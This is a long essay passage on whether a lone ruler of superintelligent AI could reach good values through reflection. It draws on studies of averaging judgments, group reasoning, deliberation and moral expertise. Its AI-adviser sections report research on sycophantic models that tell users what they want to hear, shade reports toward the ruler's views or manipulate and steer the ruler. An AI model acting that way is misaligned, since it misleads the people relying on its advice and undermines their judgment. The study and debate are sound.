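Facts and consistency may rule out many of the positions where reflection could end. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* illustrates this with the Confucian philosophers Mencius, who thought human nature was good, and Xunzi, who thought it was bad. Confucians teach people to follow the rites, a set of traditional rules of conduct. The rites can improve people who are naturally bad, but people who are naturally good seem to have little need for them. On this reading, only two of the four combinations of views about human nature and the rites are stable. If ten yes-or-no questions formed five linked pairs like this one, the number of stable positions would fall from 1,024 to 32.

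But 32 is still more than one, and the essay's author doubts that there is only one endpoint. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering can consistently want a universe with no life in it, while someone who thinks the joys of life outweigh its sorrows can consistently want one full of life, even if the two agree on every fact.

The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) relies more on human nature. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they were wiser, knew any fact they wanted to know, and had no need to cling to power. The author does not assume moral realism, and expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values far from ours, but thinks the vast majority of humans, including dictators, would want a world full of flourishing beings. The author argues that dictators have friends and people they love, and that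 they do much of their cruelty to avoid losing power. The author is at least 90% confident that things would turn out well in Putin's case.

One commenter thinks extinction would be better than giving Putin such power. The commenter argues that many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that reflection might not cure them. For example, a believer may want sinners to burn in hell because God wills it. Learning that there is no God ought to end this desire, but by then the believer may feel that a just world has a hell in it. The author replies that very few people in power are so committed to a belief, and that those who want victims probably do not want ever more of them. The commenter also imagines a ruler who saves nearly all the universe's resources to prolong their own life. The author answers that most people want descendants, who would eventually fill the cosmos.

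Neither side has much evidence about how anyone would think after centuries of reflection. The essay also mainly compares a future shaped by Putin's reflective values with an empty universe or one shaped by the values of an inhuman mind. A future could be far better than either of those and still not be near-best.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd makes the most definite prediction, that most people would end up as rough libertarian utilitarians. He thinks inconsistent or idiosyncratic preferences are unlikely to survive centuries of thought. He does not expect strict utilitarianism, despite arguments in that direction from Buddhists and the philosopher Derek Parfit. He grants exceptions, because some people want others to suffer and could keep wanting it without contradiction.

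A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* calls this "way too specific". The commenter suspects that Herd assumes other people think as he does, when most care much less about consistency than about many other things. An adviser that kept pointing out contradictions might lead a willing ruler to Herd's view, but a different adviser could correctly tell the same ruler that they would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist.

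The commenter's objection is strong if Herd means to predict where most people would end up. But his endpoint is not specific enough to ensure a near-best future. Herd himself says it leaves open how to distribute resources. Two rulers could both become libertarian utilitarians, and one might keep 5% of the cosmos for personal projects while the other kept 60%. They could also disagree about what wellbeing is or whose wellbeing counts. A libertarian utilitarian who believed digital people felt nothing would see no reason to close Rome.

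## How far one mind can correct its own errors

Anyone who returns to a problem on another day may notice something they missed. A ruler who lived for centuries could do this thousands of times, but the mistakes would cancel out only if the ruler made different ones each time.

For numerical judgments, we can calculate how much cancels. Suppose the ruler wants to estimate how many animals would starve each year in a newly planted forest. Everyone who attempts this may lean the same way, by an amount *b*, which is the shared bias. Individual estimates also scatter around that shared mistake with variance *σ*². If one mind makes all the estimates, they will tend to err together, and the correlation *ρ* measures how strongly, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The expected squared error of the average of *n* estimates is then

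*b*² + *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Making more estimates shrinks only the part divided by *n*. However many the ruler makes, *b*² and *ρσ*² remain.

Let *b* be 10, *σ* be 20 and *ρ* be 0.5. One estimate by the ruler has an expected squared error of 500, and averaging an endless series of the ruler's estimates reduces this to 300. Averaging one estimate each from two strangers with unrelated errors also gives 300, and a hundred such strangers give 104. This assumes that the strangers have the same bias as the ruler. If their bias were 20, two strangers would get 600, which is worse than one estimate by the ruler.

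Averaging *n* judgments that have a correlation of *ρ* with one another cancels as much scatter as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. This effective number of independent judgments can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation | 2 judgments | 10 judgments | Endless judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

The formula also implies that a second guess of your own is worth 1 − *ρ* times as much as a guess from an equally good stranger. It covers only repeated judgment and, like Hong and Page's model, leaves out what the ruler might learn between guesses. New evidence could reduce the bias itself.

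### Guessing again

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried to measure the value of a second guess in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then surprised them by asking for a second, different guess, either immediately (255 people) or three weeks later (173 people). In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Its squared error was about 8% lower than the first guess's for people who guessed again immediately and about 18% lower for those who waited.

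Vul and Pashler calculated that asking yourself the same question again immediately gives about a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and that waiting three weeks raises this to about a third. By the formula, those fractions correspond to correlations of roughly 0.9 and 0.67.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), using a plan they had registered in advance. Averaging each student's two guesses helped both the 471 who guessed again at once and the 140 who waited three weeks. The evidence that waiting adds anything was mixed: the average improved on the first guess by almost the same amount in both groups, but it improved on the second guess by more among those who had waited. The comparison with the first guess probably matters more, because that is the answer people would have given if asked only once.

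Much larger samples come from Dutch casinos, which invited visitors in late 2013, 2014 and 2015 to guess how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guessers shared €100,000 each year. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once.

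Here the time between guesses did seem to matter. When players entered two guesses at the same moment, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them cut the squared error by 16–18%. When several weeks passed, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and after more than five weeks averaging cut the squared error by about 30%. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the rest in other ways.

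The average of ten guesses from one player was still less accurate than the average of one guess each from two players picked at random. Van Dolder and van den Assem also estimated how many people's guesses would have to be averaged to match the average of endless guesses from one player, with unlimited time between guesses. Their estimates for the three contests ranged from 1.75 to 1.99 people, close to the limit of 2 that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.5.

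Most of the benefit of waiting came early. The part of the correlation that faded with time halved about every eight days, so only about 5% of it would be left after five weeks. The rest of the correlation came from each player's own way of misjudging the container. Each contest lasted only seven weeks, so the casino data can't rule out that a ruler might change so much in two hundred years that a new judgment would resemble a stranger's.

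The contests also show how large a shared bias can be. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and players made more than 400,000 guesses. The geometric mean of the guesses, a kind of average that suits lopsided data, was 41,278, which was no better than a typical single guess. More players of the same kind would not have helped, because people generally overestimated the number of chips.

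### Making a second guess less like the first

A ruler could deliberately try to lower the correlation. In *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, Efendić and Van de Calseyde suggest making the second guess as a friend with whom you often disagree. In five experiments with 6,425 adults, they found that this improved the average of the two guesses more than an ordinary second guess did. The ruler could also use the method on moral questions, such as by asking what a vegetarian sister would say about the forest. But the ruler would be limited to what they already know, and must have listened to the real sister to imagine her well.

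Experience may make the problem worse. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many stars they had just seen on a screen. For people without training, averaging each person's own guesses improved accuracy. Some practice with feedback made people much more accurate, but each person's guesses became so similar that averaging them no longer helped. Averaging the guesses of different people still did. A ruler who has thought about animals for three hundred years may likewise give the same answer every time, and would feel certain of it whether or not it was right.

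### Finding the flaw in an argument

Reflection involves more than averaging guesses, and one good objection can overturn a view a person has held for years. Psychologists have often studied this with a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

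In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 students. Three of the 32 students who worked alone (9%) solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If each student had a 9% chance of solving it alone, a group of that size would contain at least one solver 38–43% of the time. So the groups seem to have done more than adopt the answer of a member who already had it. The comparison is rough because the 9% is based on only three successes.

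Later experiments have found smaller but still large differences. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups succeeded, and another in which 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. We readily find reasons for what we already believe and hardly check them, but we look much harder for flaws in what others tell us. Someone alone with the cards thinks of a reason for choosing E and 4 and stops there, while in a group somebody else asks what turning over the 4 could prove.

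People may be able to criticise their own arguments but seldom do so. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues found evidence of this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They asked people to justify their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones.

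This is encouraging for the ruler, because an adviser could store the ruler's old arguments and bring them back decades later without saying whose they were. The method would catch slips in reasoning, such as choosing the wrong card. It would help less with a mistaken premise that the ruler still believes, because the ruler would accept it from anyone.

Groups have the same weakness when all their members believe the same thing. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, working alone or in groups of three to five, to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Groups judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. But on invalid arguments with conclusions that people readily believed, such as that some writers are not famous women, groups got about 50% right, compared with 61% for individuals.

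That last difference is uncertain, because the statistical test seems to count each group member as a separate result, though each group gave one joint answer. But in a second study, with 115 students, groups again did no better than individuals at judging invalid arguments. Group members have little reason to look for the flaw when none of them doubts the conclusion. The same could happen in a parliament of meat-eaters debating factory farms.

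People can correct each other's errors even when they are competing. Maciejovsky and Budescu, in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), replaced discussion with competitive auctions and found that people learned to solve the selection task about as well. They attribute this to people pooling information and to feedback from wins and losses. A ruler could easily arrange to hear what others know, but it is harder to see what would replace the feedback, since nobody pays the ruler for being right about ethics.

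### Listening and discussing

People may also change their minds before any debate begins. In 2000, twelve randomly selected residents of Far North Queensland formed a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through tropical rainforest. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports that they spent four days visiting the road, questioning experts and local people, and writing up their findings. Campaigners had long relied on powerful symbols, such as bulldozers in pristine forest or residents' right to reach their homes. The jurors came to discount these symbols, and their preferences moved much closer together.

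In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved a lot of private thought, than during the formal discussion. They conclude that internal reflection may matter far more than deliberative democrats usually suggest. In three later juries on Scottish wind farms, information was again the most consistent influence on opinions, although jurors kept changing their minds at other stages.

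The Queensland result comes from only twelve people. The information phase came first, so it may have produced the easiest changes and left fewer to come from discussion. Jurors also knew they would soon have to explain themselves to one another, which may have made them think harder. They spent much of the phase questioning witnesses who knew more than they did, so they were not reflecting alone. The study therefore suggests that a ruler could learn a great deal without debating anyone as an equal, but it gives no reason to think the ruler could do so without witnesses to question.

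In *Reflective Democracy*, Goodin (2003) proposes that citizens imagine themselves in one another's place, since millions of them cannot all talk to one another. He calls this "democratic deliberation within". A ruler could do this too, but people may imagine that others have needs like their own, a danger Habermas saw in Rawls's veil of ignorance.

Discussion can even make judgments worse. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions. People from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, the conservatives were more conservative, and people within each group disagreed less. Psychologists use the term "group polarisation" for this shift towards a more extreme version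 of the group's starting view.

Members of such a group come to share more of their errors, so by the formula a hundred of them together may be no more accurate than a few independent judges. Merely seeing other people's answers can have this effect. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed 144 students one another's estimates of factual quantities. The estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

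Discussion does not always polarise groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials and then meets in small moderated groups. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they found no regular or strong polarisation, and only a faint tendency towards moderation. The mix of people and the balanced information probably explain much of the difference from the Colorado results.

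A ruler who reflects alone is in some ways more like the Boulder groups, because every consideration comes from someone with the same starting view. But a ruler could attend something like a deliberative poll, and many societies divide their citizens into like-minded places such as Boulder and Colorado Springs. Moshman later wrote that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size and circumstances and on whether their members respect one another and one another's reasons.

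### What moral expertise protects against

These experiments don't show whether long study of ethics makes a person's judgment more reliable. Professional philosophers are the closest we have to a ruler who has spent centuries on moral questions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested them in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015).

One of their problems was a version of a well-known case in which a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers were as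 susceptible to this framing effect as other academics.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used trolley problems, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The order in which philosophers read the cases affected their judgments, again no less than it affected those of other academics. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or already had a stable opinion about them, were no more resistant. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, made no measurable difference.

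The wait was short, so we can learn little from it about what a century of thought would do. The result for specialists counts more against the ruler, because some of them had presumably worked on such cases for years. In an earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. Someone might therefore adopt a principle partly because of which example they read first, then cite that principle to defend their verdict on the example.

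Later results were slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists did a little better than the laypeople.

Many minds can partly cancel order effects. If a thousand philosophers first meet the trolley cases in different orders, the effects will tend to average out across the profession, even if no philosopher notices the bias. The ruler first meets the cases in only one order, so there is nothing to average. But if every textbook presents the cases in the same order, the profession will share the bias, and having many philosophers will not reduce it.

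### Questions without an answer key

The casino eventually counted its chips, and anyone who doubts the solution to the card puzzle can check it by turning over the 7. Most moral questions can't be checked this way, which weakens the case for groups as well as the case for a solitary ruler, though not to the same extent.

Groups are good at the card puzzle partly because a member who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Massolo and Traversi, in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos*, describe a model called "truth wins", in which one correct member is enough for the whole group to answer correctly. Suppose one person in a group of six is right that digital minds can suffer. That person may have good arguments but no proof, and the other five may outvote them. We should therefore not expect groups to come close to Moshman and Geil's 75% in moral debate.

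Without an answer key, a solitary thinker also lacks the most obvious way to discover a personal bias. A player who learned the true number of chips could see that they always guessed too high and adjust. A ruler who has always given animals too little weight will never get such a correction, and may take their own consistency as a sign of accuracy. Someone who disagrees at least gives the ruler a reason to look again, even if neither can prove the other wrong.

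Averaging, unlike "truth wins", does not depend on anyone recognising the right answer, because errors in different directions cancel. Moral judgments may be harder for a single mind to correct than guesses about the contents of a jar. Van Dolder and van den Assem point out that all their players looked at the same container, which left few ways for one person's errors to differ from another's. They expect personal biases to have more sources in most other settings, and guessing again to help even less there. Two people's views on slavery or meat can differ because of their religion, their income and the people they grew up with. A ruler who consulted only themselves would keep all the errors that came from their own background.

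If there is a moral truth that everyone is trying to find, having no known answers to check against probably hurts a solitary ruler more than a varied group. The group loses this advantage with biases that nearly all humans share, such as a preference for our own species, because neither the ruler nor the group can average them out.

Subjectivists have less reason to accept the comparison. The players were all trying to count the same chips, but on a subjectivist view a stranger who disagrees with the ruler may be correctly aiming at a different target. Averaging their views could move the ruler further from the ruler's own target. Strangers could still correct the ruler's facts and logic, but the formula gives the ruler no reason to move towards them where their values really differ.

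## Whether AI advisers would be independent critics

A superintelligent adviser could catch far more of the ruler's mistakes than any stranger, but the ruler owns it and can change how it talks. Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether the ruler would hear anything unwelcome from it.

Herd thinks AI advisers would be independent critics. He accepts that today's AI systems have a strong tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that their immediate successors will too. But he argues that an AI able to out-plan every human must be very good at telling truth from imagination, so it would hardly flatter the ruler unless asked to. People who deceive themselves usually don't notice they are doing it, but a ruler who told the AI to soften its criticism would remember giving the order. Herd also thinks that choosing to deceive yourself is a weakness, and unlikely in someone driven enough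 to seize control of civilisation.

cousin_it answers that no ruler would accept an honest adviser in the first place. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, on this view, and now they want a yes-man AI. cousin_it's example is the United States government, which demanded that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict officials. A ruler whose AI always agreed could drift into a private world where other people seemed less important, or even less real.

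Herd concedes much of this in a footnote. He writes that people pull away from those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency will lead leaders to explicitly tell their AI to be sycophantic. He treats this mainly as a short-term problem, and his hope for the long term seems to depend on the ruler remembering the request and eventually withdrawing it.

A ruler may not reliably remember what they told the AI. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models people whose feelings depend on what they expect to happen, and who therefore choose how to interpret and recall news about the future. A ruler who told the AI in year 3 to be kinder about Rome might remember in year 40 that they had asked for balance. The model shows how people could mislead themselves in this way, but not how likely a ruler is to do so.

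Herd's argument also covers only flattery that the AI doesn't notice. An AI that knows the truth can still withhold it, and the better it understands the ruler, the better it can flatter them. Whether it does depends more on what its training rewarded than on its intelligence.

### Rewards for agreement

Employers can create yes-men without meaning to. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that pays a worker to find something out but has no objective way to check the report. The boss compares it with her own opinion and pays more when the two match. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, because careful work will usually be closer to her opinion than a guess. But a worker who has some idea of her opinion can match it more closely by shading the report towards it.

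In a simplified version, the ruler asks how many animals would starve each year in a new forest. The adviser's investigation points to 900 million, and palace gossip suggests that the ruler believes the figure is about 300 million. Suppose the investigation, the ruler's opinion and the gossip all have independent errors of the same typical size, and the ruler pays the adviser more for an answer closer to the ruler's opinion. The gossip differs from that opinion only by its own error, while the investigation differs from it by both its own error and the ruler's. The adviser therefore gives the gossip twice the weight and reports (900 + 2 × 300)/3 = 500 million.

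If the adviser had heard no gossip about the ruler's estimate of 300, it would report its own honest estimate of 900. If gossip told it exactly what the ruler thought, it would repeat the 300 and the ruler would learn nothing. A superintelligent adviser would probably know the ruler's view almost exactly, so greater intelligence makes the reports worse if the ruler rewards agreement.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that better contracts can secure both effort and honesty. But someone has to want honest reports enough to write such a contract. Block (2001), in a *Comment* on Prendergast's article, argues that firms are under pressure to want them, since those that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to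 go bankrupt, while governments are under little or no such pressure. Block is a committed free-marketeer, and his argument may overstate the pressure on firms, since plenty of badly advised ones survive for decades. Still, a ruler with no rivals is an extreme case of the weak pressure he describes in governments, because nobody is waiting to take over when the advice turns out to be wrong.

An adviser may pander even without pay, just to be useful. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who largely shares the decision-maker's preferences but places less value on doing nothing. The decision-maker can reject every proposal, so the adviser tends to recommend proposals that will look better, even when a different one would benefit them both more. An adviser who thought the ruler should close Rome might recommend safer swords instead, because the ruler would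 probably accept that.

Training an AI on user approval creates a situation like the one in Prendergast's firm. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the AI to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the AI learns to agree. According to *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy in long conversations, Sharma and colleagues linked sycophancy to a preference for agreement in both human raters and preference models. Wei and colleagues showed that a small amount of extra training on artificial examples can reduce sycophancy.

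An AI adviser differs from Prendergast's worker in some ways. The worker flatters his boss to earn more and would stop if the pay stopped, but an AI can keep a habit it learned in training after the reward for it has gone. The boss also wants the truth but can't recognise it, while people who rate an AI may simply enjoy praise. Developers have an advantage over the firm, too. They don't have to pay an AI to make it work hard, so they could stop rewarding agreement without losing effort, and they can train it on problems with known answers. These advantages don't protect a ruler who owns the developer and has the AI trained to win their approval.

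### What people prefer

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions. On requests for personal advice, the models did so about 50% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them on average 51% of the time that they were not at fault.

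In one of their experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who had a sycophantic AI ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

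The conflicts were minor, and the researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone later apologised. But the other person's side of the story is what the ruler needs to hear about the gladiators.

A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under different standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, another was told to agree and validate even at the expense of accuracy, a third was a milder sycophantic version, and a baseline had no such instructions. The versions responded very differently when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

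| Standing instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 200 people then discussed contested policies with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for help with emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on these ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, but the accurate version made people more likely to lose some confidence in their views.

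Both sides of the dispute can use these results. A few lines of instructions were enough to produce a yes-man, so a ruler who wanted one could easily get one. But instructions just as short also made the model much more honest, which supports Herd's view that sycophancy is a fault developers can fix.

Both studies tested systems far less capable than a superintelligent AI, so they can't establish whether one would flatter by accident. Their findings about people probably carry over better, since the ruler is a person. People like an AI less when it doesn't give in to their disagreement, and the ruler, unlike the people studied, can have it rebuilt.

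The ruler may never need to give the order that Herd thinks they would remember. Suppose the ruler tries five advisers for a month each and keeps the one whose company is most satisfying. The ruler could sincerely believe that this adviser was the wisest.

### A thousand advisers

A ruler worried about this could consult many AIs and look for the ones that disagree. How much this helps depends on whether the AIs make different mistakes.

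*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice tests. On one test, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

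The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but 20 different models could also all give a low rating to an unusual and excellent résumé.

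The earlier formula on averaging uses the correlation between the advisers' errors, but the 60% above is a rate of agreement. The nearest figure is from the résumés, where the gaps between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. That probably overstates the correlation between the models' own errors, because any mistake in a human rating shifts every model's gap in the same direction.

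With an illustrative correlation of 0.6, a thousand advisers would be equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.6), or about 1.7, independent ones. The first ten would already be equivalent to about 1.6, so the other 990 would add almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.1, the thousand would be equivalent to about ten.

The advice could still be good. Each adviser might be far more accurate than any human, since the formula only measures how much the ruler gains by consulting more of them. On questions with checkable answers, better AIs may also make few errors, shared or not. But answers to moral questions can rarely be checked, so a shared bias could persist however intelligent the advisers became. If the same ruler's approval shaped all thousand advisers, they would share that bias by design.

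Critics also have to think of objections, which is a different skill from choosing among answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

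Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. They found that answers expressing clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7. But only 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs in the original study, so some of the sameness is real. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how varied their answers would be.

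Schaeffer and colleagues also asked models to be more original, for example by telling them to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The strongest wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. A ruler who asked a thousand such models what was wrong with Rome might hear the same objection several hundred times. Asking for unusual objections would help the ruler notice some of the rarer ones, but it might not produce any new ones.

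### Deferring and steering

Suppose the ruler avoids flattery and has an adviser that argues as well as it can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI argues, using four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again.

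The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win large bonuses. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

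The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached against the AI that beat them. The text conversations were about British policy and typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. But a superintelligent adviser would presumably be at least as persuasive as these systems, and it would have centuries to talk to the same person.

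In these experiments, the researchers decided which side the AI would argue for. If an AI adviser can correct the ruler, then anyone else who decides what it argues for can also use it to steer the ruler.

An AI adviser that took the ruler's present values as given would work out that the ruler loves Rome and help to run it better, but it would leave the ruler's moral errors uncorrected. An adviser that cared about the gladiators and could out-argue any human might get the arena closed within a year, but the decision would come from the adviser's values or those of whoever trained it. If its makers had believed that digital people feel nothing, it might have argued just as persuasively for building a second arena.

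Even a weakly persuasive adviser could greatly change a long-lived ruler's values. Suppose each year of advice moves the ruler's values 1% of the remaining distance towards the adviser's, and nothing else changes them. After 300 years, they will have moved 95% of the way. A thousand advisers would partly cancel out one another's influence if their values differed, but would all push the ruler in the same direction if their values were similar.

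If the adviser's values are correct, the ruler may end up with correct values too, but the ruler's own reflection will have contributed little. The result is close to the handover that Bentham's Bulldog proposes, except that nobody has tested the AI first and the ruler thinks they are still in charge.

An adviser could try to avoid both problems by giving facts and arguments without recommending anything. This would help, but the adviser would still have to choose what to mention and in what order. A ruler who hears about the gladiators' deaths before visiting the beautiful new forum may come to a different view from one who hears about them afterwards. If the adviser can predict both outcomes, it can't avoid influencing the ruler, even if it would rather not.

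### Advice that survives checking

We don't usually think a doctor has taken over a patient's life by talking them out of smoking. The patient can look up the evidence, ask another doctor and find out how the first one persuaded them, and will probably still be glad of the advice. The ruler's AI adviser could likewise change the ruler's mind only in ways that the ruler would endorse after checking what it had done and why.

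This rules out much manipulation. The ruler would probably object on learning that the adviser had brought up Rome on the anniversary of a friend's death because grief makes the ruler easier to persuade. If the adviser instead pointed out that the ruler had condemned the same cruelty elsewhere, the ruler might be annoyed but could hardly call it a trick.

The ruler should also ask whether the adviser could have persuaded them of the opposite. Suppose the ruler thinks it equally likely that the gladiators matter and that they don't. If the adviser could convince the ruler that they matter nine times in ten, whether or not it was true, being convinced should leave the odds even. If the adviser would succeed nine times in ten when the claim was true but only three times in ten when it was false, being convinced should raise the ruler's confidence to 75%. For factual questions, the ruler could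 estimate these rates by having the adviser argue for claims whose truth they could look up later. For moral questions, the ruler could have the adviser argue both sides to simulated copies of the ruler. This would show whether the adviser can persuade the ruler of either side, but not which side is right.

If a ruler waits until after changing their mind to check whether the persuasion was fair, they will judge it by their new values and may approve of whatever produced those values, as Carlsmith's readers approve of the novel that made them egoists. Writing down beforehand what counts as fair persuasion avoids this, but may rule out arguments that the ruler would need more wisdom to appreciate.

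Checking therefore works best on advice the ruler could almost have worked out alone, such as a forecast they can test or a contradiction they can see once someone points it out. It works worst on ideas far beyond the ruler's present understanding, and a near-best future may depend on some of those. More time would narrow the gap. The tie between coached debaters and a slowed-down AI suggests that a ruler could insist on short messages and long pauses, and a ruler with centuries to spare has time for this. But a superintelligent adviser might need only fifty words to persuade the ruler, so it is much less certain that these limits would hold it back.

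The ruler might ask other AIs to check the advice. But when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. If the ruler's advisers all undervalue digital minds, an AI with the same fault will approve their advice.

Rewarding advisers for passing the check may also bring back Prendergast's problem. They would learn what the ruler tends to endorse on inspection. That is a better target than what the ruler enjoys hearing, but it is still the ruler's opinion.

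People who trained their own AIs on other values would be better critics, as long as the ruler could not retrain those AIs or cut off their computing power. They would be less likely to make the same errors as the ruler, and they would not need the ruler's approval. But the ruler would then have to give up sole control of powerful AI.

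## Whether secure power and a very long life keep a mind open

A ruler who refuses to share control can still choose to listen to others. Whether they would keep listening for centuries depends on what secure power and a very long life do to a mind.

### Contested and secure power

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together through most of history, but he blames the cruelty on the struggle for power. Many monarchs knew that if they lost the throne, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. People in that position learn to see others as threats. Herd thinks a ruler with no rivals would have little need for defensive and competitive instincts, and says that secure power "purifies". He also believes that people change over their lives much more than we usually assume, so better circumstances would eventually improve a ruler's character as well as their behaviour.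 He calls the evidence for this from psychology indirect.

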